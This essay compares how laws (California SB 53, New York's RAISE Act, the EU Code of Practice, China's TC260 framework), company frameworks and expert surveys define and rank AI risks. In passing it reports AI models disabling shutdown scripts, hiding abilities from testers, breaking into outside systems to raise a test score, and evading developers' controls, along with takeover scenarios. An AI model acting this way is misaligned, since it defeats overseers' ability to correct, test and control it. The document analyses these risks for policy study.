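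Dai concludes that, for people concerned about existential risk, work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm. Dai thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, and considers this almost as good as solving them. Dai came to this idea by trying to understand why it felt bad to hear that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, despite having long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. Carlsmith has since written about one of Dai's concerns in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), which treats such AI as an important part of solving alignment.

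Many readers agreed with Dai, but several questioned whether leaders will wait for solutions to problems they understand. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competition would lead companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that the argument could be restated for whichever safety problems do delay a release. That keeps the argument valid, but if very few problems delay a release, solving the others does not bring it forward, so the criticism does not apply to most legible safety work.

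Another objection is that the best time to work on a problem may be just after it becomes legible, when researchers can run experiments on it. Dai also acknowledges the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that solving a legible problem can be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one. For instance, people may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones.

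Other readers thought the philosophical problems could wait, because people could first build a "corrigible" AI, one that lets them correct it, and work out the answers later with its help. Dai worries that the people doing the correcting may have bad values or change right answers to wrong ones. Waiting is also risky if the AI has to make irreversible decisions in the meantime.

When readers asked for examples, Dai at first declined to add any to the post, reasoning that people tend to dismiss illegible problems as unreal because they don't see them. That is a fair point about how people react, but it also protects bad examples from criticism. Dai later published a list that included decision theory, human status-seeking and the effects of AI-granted power on people's values. Some of the listed problems had become more legible over the years, but others were still obscure to many of the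 people who mattered.

Dai doubted that all of these problems could become legible in time, even with the greatest plausible effort. A more practical goal might be to convince decision-makers that important problems they can't see probably exist, so it would be risky to release an AI just because every problem they *can* see looks solved. But there could always be another unseen problem, so a decision-maker who accepts this warning needs some standard for when the search has been thorough enough.

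### Do long lists dilute effort?

One of Dai's readers welcomed published lists of neglected problems but suspected that many entries would be "neglected for good reason". On this view, legibility is a fairly good guide to importance, and Dai's advice could draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems towards fruitless speculation. If 100 researchers split equally among 35 entries, each entry would have fewer than three.

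Dickens takes all the problems seriously but reaches a similar conclusion about working on them one at a time. Some resemble philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and he doesn't expect much in the next ten. He thinks researchers might get lucky and solve one problem before transformative AI arrives, but are extremely unlikely to solve them all. He prefers work that helps with many problems at once and thinks a pause in frontier development is the best option, although he doubts it is achievable.

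A critic replied that if people can make progress on these problems, human-level AI should be able to as well. But Dickens had already argued that AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. Superintelligence could then arrive before people or AI had solved the philosophical problems.

Dai also worries that a movement formed to solve these problems could attract people whose careers and status depend on having solutions, and that they might then resist a pause. Dai therefore wants anyone who starts such a movement to say early on that the problems may not be solvable in time.

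The dilution objection is strong when a list is used to divide up money and staff, since the entries overlap and differ greatly in plausibility. It is weaker when the list is used as a checklist, as Dai intended. A reviewer can spend five minutes asking whether a new system could lock in its developers' values without funding a research programme on the question. One reader of the original list suggested looking for simple measures that address several entries at once, because these are also more likely to work against dangers that nobody has listed.

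## What do laws and company frameworks count as AI risk?

A reviewer can choose whether to use Wei Dai's checklist, but companies have to look for the dangers a legislature lists in law and can usually ignore others. California, New York, the European Union and China have all published lists for developers of advanced AI. California and New York share a short list. The European and Chinese lists are much longer, but leave more to the judgement of companies and regulators.

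Three cases help to compare them. In the first, criminals use AI to steal small sums from millions of people over several years. In the second, several firms' trading agents turn an ordinary sale into a crash, as in the pension-fund example. In the third, a government uses AI against its own citizens.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Later refinements count towards the total, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning exceeds the threshold. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

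For a risk to be catastrophic under SB 53, it must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
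- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. The second exclusion puts the idea of marginal risk into law.

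The condition about human oversight may exclude more than the legislature intended. Suppose a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's network. If that direction counts as meaningful oversight, the attack is not on the list, no matter how many patients die, unless the model also evades someone's control. Yet the legislature's findings in SB 53 name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a possible source of catastrophic risk. A court might decide that a criminal's supervision doesn't count as meaningful oversight.

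The thefts are a borderline case because SB 53 doesn't define "incident". If a model takes $600 from each of two million people, the total is $1.2 billion. Those losses might qualify as a single incident if they came from one automated campaign, but not if they came from thousands of unrelated swindlers.

The trading crash falls outside the definition whatever its size, because selling shares is not one of the listed acts and the agents never escaped their firms' control. Investors' losses might otherwise count towards the $1 billion, since property includes intangible property.

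Government misuse of AI usually falls outside the list too. Unlawful federal activity and the conduct of other governments are not exempt, but they count only if they match something on the list, and using AI to track dissidents doesn't. One of Forethought's coup scenarios might match, because an army's AI that secretly obeyed someone else would arguably be evading its user's control.

New York's RAISE Act was amended to adopt California's term "catastrophic risk" and its definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the two states require identical frameworks. The Act takes effect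 on 1 January 2027. Its oversight office will be inside New York's Department of Financial Services, although the definition leaves out the trading crash.

SB 53 sets a lower threshold for some of the incidents that developers must report. Loss of control of a model counts if it injures even one person. Deception can count without any injury if a model uses it to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

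The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to classify under these rules, because lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived OpenAI when they got past its controls. If an unsupervised model stole $900 million without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it, because the loss would fall below the threshold for financial harm.

### The European Union

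The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The chapter sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a risk to count as systemic.

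Every company that signs has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack entry includes making attacks easier for malicious people to carry out, so it covers a gang that uses AI to attack a hospital.

Companies must also list other risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples that include risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power. Each company then decides which of these risks its model poses.

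Small thefts can qualify as a systemic risk because the Code does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and a model's reach is a reason to treat a risk as systemic. But the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities. If a much older model could write the same fraudulent messages, a developer could reasonably leave them out.

The Code comes closest to covering the trading crash. It lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict between AI systems as potential sources of systemic risk, and Hammond and colleagues describe all three. But none of them is among the four risks that every company must examine, so a developer may consider them and conclude that they pose no systemic risk. The developer may also know little about how trading firms have set up their agents. The firms know, but the chapter applies to companies that develop models, not to those that only use them.

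A developer could identify government misuse as a risk through the Code's examples about fundamental rights or the concentration of power. It would then have to decide whether the risk was acceptable before releasing the model, although the government would have no duties under the Code. Companies also have to protect their models against insiders, and the Code's examples of insiders include senior management. That addresses part of Forethought's concern about executives. But these measures mainly guard against theft and unauthorised access, so they might not stop a chief executive who has the authority to change how employees train a model.

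### China

China's framework is guidance rather than law, and officials have published a new version every year since 2024. The current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator. The framework sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

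SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, that the TC260 committee introduced in 2025. The framework grades risks on these levels instead of setting a minimum number of casualties. The grade depends on how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covered inherent and application risks, and version 2.0 added derivative ones. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They found that it covers job losses, weapons and loss of control more fully and adds warnings about models that anyone can download and modify. They attribute the changes partly to the worldwide spread of such models. China Daily reported that version 2.0 also warns about the electricity,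 land and water that computing centres consume.

Version 3.0 pays closer attention to AI agents and to "embodied" AI, such as robots. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng attributes this to models having moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks on their own. Version 3.0 also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real outside systems to improve a test score.

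Harm from many small incidents fits this framework well, because wide use raises a risk's grade and the list of risks includes gradual job loss.

TC260 also covers interaction between systems, but mainly between physical machines. It warns that a fault in one machine could spread through a warehouse, a fleet of connected vehicles or a swarm of drones. Its separate entry on agents covers problems such as stolen credentials, misunderstood goals and corrupted memory, which can all affect an agent working alone. Trading agents aren't physical machines, so the pension-fund crash doesn't clearly belong under either entry.

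Government misuse is the hardest case to classify. According to Sheehan and Singer, the desire to control politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, so officials may regard this control as a safeguard while their critics call it misuse. The framework does list other governments' export controls as a danger to the supply of chips and software.

The framework has no legal force, but it may still lead to binding rules. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

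### Company frameworks

Several large developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. California now requires large frontier developers to publish them, and New York will do the same starting in January. But each company still sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) used "Critical Capability Levels" for both misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The company committed to testing whether a model was approaching one of these levels and to applying safeguards.

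Levels like these measure what a single model can do. The trading agents needed no dangerous ability and deceived nobody, so a model could stay below every level and still contribute to the crash. The technical safety paper by Shah and colleagues at the same company likewise set structural risks aside. Its definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent, so a government that used a model exactly as its contract allowed might not be misusing it.

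The treatment of some risks, such as persuasion, depends on where a company operates. A company that signs the EU's Code has to assess harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. One reason given in the Code is the danger to democratic processes and fundamental rights. California's SB 53 doesn't list manipulation, so its list wouldn't cover a model that persuaded millions of people to refuse a vaccine, even if that contributed to thousands of deaths.

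The table sets out how each text would treat the three cases.

| Text | Threshold | Listed dangers | Many small thefts | Several firms' trading agents | A government's own misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Help with weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattacks, evading control | Only if they form one incident | No | Rarely: lawful federal activity is exempt, and other conduct must match the list |
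| EU Code of Practice | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and others that the developer identifies | Yes, if specific to advanced capabilities | Possibly: interaction is a listed source | Possibly, through fundamental rights or concentration of power |
| China's Framework 3.0 | None: five grades of risk | Inherent, application and derivative risks | Yes | Unclear: the entry on groups concerns physical systems | Unclear |
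| Google DeepMind's framework, version 2.0 | Capability levels that the company sets | Misuse and deceptive alignment | Only if the model reaches a level | No | Only if the use counts as misuse |

### A map of 1,000 documents

These texts are a tiny sample of what governments and companies have written about AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that classified more than 1,000 documents by risks covered, sector, people or organisations involved, stage of the AI system's life, kind of system and legislative status. The researchers worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and took the documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, standards and other governance texts.

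Legislative status matters when reading any count of risks. AGORA contains both SB 53, which carries civil penalties, and Google DeepMind's voluntary framework. A simple count would weight them equally.

A count of mentions can also overstate what the documents require. SB 53's findings mention hacking without any condition about human oversight, but the definition that creates the duties is narrower. The EU's Code mentions non-human welfare once, as an example for companies to consider. A researcher could fairly record both texts as covering these risks, so the number of documents that mention a risk is best read as an upper limit on the number that require somebody to act on it.

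### The case for a short list

Legislatures may be able to pass only a short list of risks. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose another approach. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it relied on transparency. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that New York's final law is also narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed in June 2025.

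A short list also limits the burden on companies. Few small companies could afford the tests that the EU chapter requires. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest their inclusion.

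Enforcement is easier when outsiders can check whether a rule applies. When California's officials review which companies SB 53 covers, they must consider whether outsiders can check that a developer is covered and whether the developer can tell before training begins. The EU's Code requires measurable capability tiers for the four risks that every company examines, but for other risks a company may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable.

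This argument supports thresholds for computing power and revenue better than a threshold of 50 casualties. An auditor can check a company's revenue this year but can't count the victims of an incident that hasn't happened. Before a disaster, the company and the state have to argue about whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", and a precise casualty threshold does little to settle that.

Defenders of short lists can also point to other laws. Most American state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips, so a law about catastrophes doesn't need to cover those harms too. The thieves in the first case would be breaking existing fraud laws, and a financial regulator could investigate the crash.

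### What nobody has to test

But developers may never test for a danger that isn't on the list. Fraud laws punish a thief after the theft, while the new frontier laws are useful because they make developers examine a model beforehand. Other laws don't make up for a danger's absence from the list unless they impose a similar duty. In the trading case, SB 53 doesn't require the model's developer to test many agents together, and each trading firm can see only its own agents. A financial regulator could arrange a joint test, as the Bank of England's simulations suggest, but it would need authority over the firms and enough information about their agents.

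SB 53 doesn't require officials to look for new dangers to add to its list, though they could add dangers as they learn about them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must annually review the three definitions that determine which companies the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so a change to the dangers the law covers will depend on legislators taking up the question themselves.

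The EU's Code does more to find unlisted dangers. When companies list possible risks, they must consider outside evidence, which can include incident records and interviews with people a model affects. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, although the Code requires these tests as part of assessing risks that a company has already identified.

Regulators also need people to do this work. In their statement on the Code, the experts who led its drafting praised the staff of the EU's AI Office but said urgent deadlines took up all their time. It was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier and think about what they meant for the office. The experts asked the Commission to set up a foresight unit to do this.

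## What did expert surveys ask, and what did they miss?

Several teams of researchers have surveyed specialists about which AI dangers worry them. Their headline estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from less than 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Much of that spread arises because the surveys asked different people about different events and periods. The questions also limit what experts can report.

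### Five scenarios and "other"

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran their survey in 2020 and published it in 2021. Critics had by then challenged the original takeover scenarios, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. The three wanted to find out which of these scenarios researchers thought most plausible. They sent the survey to 135 people in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

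Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, under a definition broad enough to include a failure to use AI well. They then divided 100 per cent among six options:

- "Superintelligence", in which a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- part 1 of "What failure looks like", an essay by Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity loses influence over the future
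- part 2 of the same essay, in which AI systems that came to seek influence during training eventually take control
- a war between people that AI made worse, and that would not have been catastrophic without it
- deliberate misuse of AI, outside such a war
- other scenarios

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each named scenario and 20 per cent for "other". These figures add up to well under 100 per cent, which can happen with medians even when each person's answers add up to 100. Suppose three people divide 100 per cent among three scenarios, and each gives 80 per cent to a different one and 10 per cent to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 10 per cent, so the medians total 30, while the averages are 33.3 per cent each and total 100. The survey's averages were also higher than its medians, at 15 to 18 per cent for the named scenarios and 25 per cent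 for "other".

For the same reason, adding the medians for the first three scenarios gives at most 37.5 per cent. Adding each respondent's answers first and then taking the median gives 50 per cent. So the typical respondent split the probability evenly between some form of takeover by misaligned AI and everything else.

The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 5 per cent or less. Respondents were generally unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

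Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind under "other". Most of these had no public write-up, and the rest had received less study than the five on the list. But the 20 per cent figure covers the whole "other" category, which contains an unknown number of scenarios, so it doesn't show that any one of them was likelier than war or misuse.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advise readers to treat the results as signposts and say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They acknowledge, among other problems, that the scenarios can overlap. For example, a war might give influence-seeking AI a chance to take control, and a respondent who expected this had to pick one option or split their estimate between two. The results also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since every respondent had to assume one.

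### 272 experts and 24 risks

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland put a much longer list to 272 specialists from 37 countries. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, an anonymous multi-round survey. The experts gave their ratings in September 2025, then saw one another's answers and comments and could revise their own answers in October and November. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

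The list consisted of the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

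The scale covered ten areas of harm. Three of them show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
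| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the group that led the study, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. If two experts both gave a risk 20 per cent, one may have been thinking of a pandemic and the other of a wave of cybercrime.

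The financial threshold is also closer to current losses than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. (After the change, a loss of $50 billion fits no level.) They asked about harm "over the next 5 years" without saying whether to count a single event or add up the losses. If an expert added them up, a type of fraud that cost $20 billion a year would be catastrophic by 2030.

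These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
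| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Misalignment isn't among them, although experts gave it about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. Average severity also depends on the points experts gave to the lower levels, so a risk likely to do moderate damage can outrank one that may do either very little or a great deal.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe without new safeguards. This count became the study's best-known result, but it is uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10 per cent, and the researchers say that small changes to the harm scale could move individual risks across that threshold. They chose 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing the risks, and they describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

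Readers also cannot add the figures together, because the risks overlap. The five in the table would come to 90 per cent, but AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, includes the same warning. It also quotes Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, saying that people would find risks this high intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That is probably true of a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths, but it is less clear for a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 billion, and the survey combined the two outcomes.

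### Why forecasting tournaments gave far lower figures

Forecasters in tournaments estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The Delphi researchers attribute the gap between these estimates and those in their own study mainly to the threshold for a catastrophe, which was about 800 million deaths in one of the tournaments and 1 million in their study. That tournament's definition would also have excluded a purely financial disaster.

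Survey results also depend on who is asked. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, several groups estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3 per cent, about eight times the 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Delphi researchers chose specialists because generalist forecasters may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accept that this probably made the probabilities less well calibrated. No one has put the Delphi questions to superforecasters, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the surveys comes from the threshold and how much from the choice of people.

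### A risk with no column for its harm

AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, and 48 experts said they knew the subject. But none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system. The survey's instructions suggested using the area for human and civil rights instead, and adjusting it "where appropriate". Experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than how important they thought the risk was.

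The questions about who was vulnerable had the same problem. Experts could choose among seven roles, such as developer or user, and 14 industries, all made up of people or human institutions. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main figures, reported its ratings separately, and warned that low scores do not mean experts thought the risk unimportant. They think the survey probably undercounts harm to animals too.

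The written comments are more informative than the scores. One expert was more than 99.999 per cent sure that the risk amounted to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, we might immediately cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Another thought current systems were very unlikely to have any welfare, and worried instead that people would make harmful decisions because they believed these systems did. That expert thought catastrophic decisions of this kind were reasonably likely in the 2030s.

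These two pathways have different victims. The survey's harm scale could not record the first pathway, and it could record the second, which harms people, only if the harm occurred before the survey's period ended in September 2030.

The same cut-off affects any slow pathway. Experts who consider gradual disempowerment or value lock-in the greatest dangers of the century would still rate them low on a question about harm by 2030. Such a question also can't measure how soon people need to act. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might fall within the next five years, even if the outcomes came later.

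### Eighth or twentieth?

At the end of the survey, all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most from the list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation, with 23.5 per cent. Overreliance, which covers unsafe trust in AI and emotional dependence on it, came eighth, though it had ranked twentieth by severity.

The Delphi researchers offer two explanations. Experts rated severity only in fields they knew but could choose any risk as a top concern, so overreliance may be easy for people in other fields to worry about. Or the experts may have been thinking of harm that the scale didn't measure. It had columns for deaths, money and privacy, but none for lost judgement, weaker skills or fewer friendships. One expert who chose overreliance described a gradual erosion of critical judgement that "evolves silently" and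 is hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI.

This could be checked against the study's public data. If the 111 experts who knew the subject also chose overreliance as a top concern, despite its low severity score, the gap in the scale is the better explanation. If most of the votes came from experts in other fields, the first explanation is more likely.

### Causes rated as if they were harms

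The 24 categories mix sources of risk with harms, and experts handled this differently. One expert considered multi-agent risk "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in its own right. Another gave the lack of transparency in AI systems a low score because its effects would be covered by other categories. But competitive dynamics, also a source of risk, was among the top five, so many experts must have counted the harm that competition could cause.

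A low score for a source can therefore mean either that an expert thought it harmless or that the expert counted its effects elsewhere. Low scores for multi-agent risk, which few taxonomies mention, are especially likely to be ambiguous in this way.

Like the Repository, the survey had no way to record links between entries. The expert who worried about human agency suspected that multi-agent risk could be a key mechanism behind its loss. In this scenario, society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents, lose track of what they were doing, and be unable to switch them off. The list had entries for both the cause and the result, but the link between them appears only in the comments.

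### What AI researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts surveys a different group, people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who took part in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading journals and conferences, and 15 per cent of those it contacted responded. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but researchers were still relying on the 2023 answers in November 2026.

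In the best-known question, experts estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the average was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. MIT's Delphi study reported averages, so 16.2 per cent is the right figure for comparing the two surveys.

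AI Impacts asked another random group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broad question. These answers are inconsistent if both groups understood the questions in the same way, because loss of control is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. But the groups differed less than their medians did, as 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent for the narrow question and 47 per cent did for the broad one. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from 5 to 10.

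In a separate part of the survey, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six per cent thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may have scored highly because it seemed likely, disastrous, or both.

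The survey gives a probability of extinction and a list of pathways, but no probability for each pathway, so readers cannot tell how much of the 5 per cent comes from engineered viruses and how much from misaligned systems. Respondents could add an "other" concern, but only 115 did. The remaining 1,230 may have thought the list complete or may not have wanted to write one in.

It would help if AI Impacts followed the extinction question by asking people for the most likely primary cause. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models both questions, with four categories of cause to choose from. The models' answers reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, so they add little evidence about the risk itself.

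Critics have suspected that researchers who worry about extinction were more willing to take part. AI Impacts answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent. This is a good defence against bias, but it also weakens the figure as *expert* judgement, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as respondents overall.

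### Panels that forecast measurable events

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since started a three-year project, usually called LEAP, with monthly surveys. Its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers computer scientists, economists and other specialists as well as the general public. Superforecasters also take part (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

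Many of LEAP's questions will eventually have clear answers. For example, the median expert predicted that 15 per cent of adults would use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, up from 6 per cent. Researchers can check this in 2030 and learn whose forecasts to trust, whereas nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true. But the question covers only one possible source of overreliance and leaves out the rest of the pathway, including how many of these users are harmed.

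LEAP also asked about three general scenarios, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario assumes very fast progress. A panelist who expected less progress had no scenario to choose. That is a flaw in the design even if AI does advance as fast as the slow scenario assumes.

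The wording of LEAP's question also led to a reporting error. LEAP asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress, a different quantity. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a one-in-four chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both would answer 25 per cent. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, pointed out the mistake, and the institute then corrected the wording in its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

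In a smaller pilot with the same institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how AI progress and its effects on society would change if certain hypothetical results came about. This format suits pathways because respondents estimate how likely one step is once another has happened. Eighteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but the Delphi study could have used the format to ask how likely a race was to lead to a release of unsafe systems.

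### Ranking research instead of dangers

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and by how much progress further work could bring. These ratings are more useful to a funder than a list of concerns. The Delphi researchers say that not asking a similar question about remedies was a limitation of their own study.

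But a ranking of research areas is a poor guide to which dangers are greatest. Experts may give a serious danger a low score because they doubt that research would help, and they can't rate a pathway that nobody has turned into a research area.

### Who was asked

The people in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey worked on AI safety or governance, so most had already decided that the risks were worth working on. Experts in the Delphi study needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Some were invited and others volunteered through a public form, and the researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other specialists. Nine of the experts worked for a frontier AI company. Of the 211 who gave their region, 167 were in Europe or North America, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa.

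*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of people who publish AI research may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field.

A self-selected sample can produce a very different figure. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. The sample is only part of the explanation, because the organisers had also changed the wording and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

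### Three pathways in three surveys

An expert's worry could get into the results only if the questionnaire had somewhere to put it.

| Survey | Trading agents crash a market | People gradually and permanently lose influence in the 2040s | AI systems suffer on a vast scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | No: humanity recovers | Yes, under part 1 of "What failure looks like" | Only under "other" |
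| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Yes, if it happens by September 2030, but divided among several entries | No: too late | Named as a risk, but with no column for the harm |
| Grace and colleagues | Only under "other" | Yes, as "disempowerment", but without the cause | Only under "other" |

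## How much does a fixed list hide, and how can missing pathways be found?

Adding an "other" option to a questionnaire may not make up for the worries its list leaves out. In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how likely various causes were when a car wouldn't start. If a cause was left off the list, its probability should have moved to "other". But when the list omitted common causes, people gave "other" far less probability than those causes warranted, and professional mechanics made the same mistake.

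### The car that would not start

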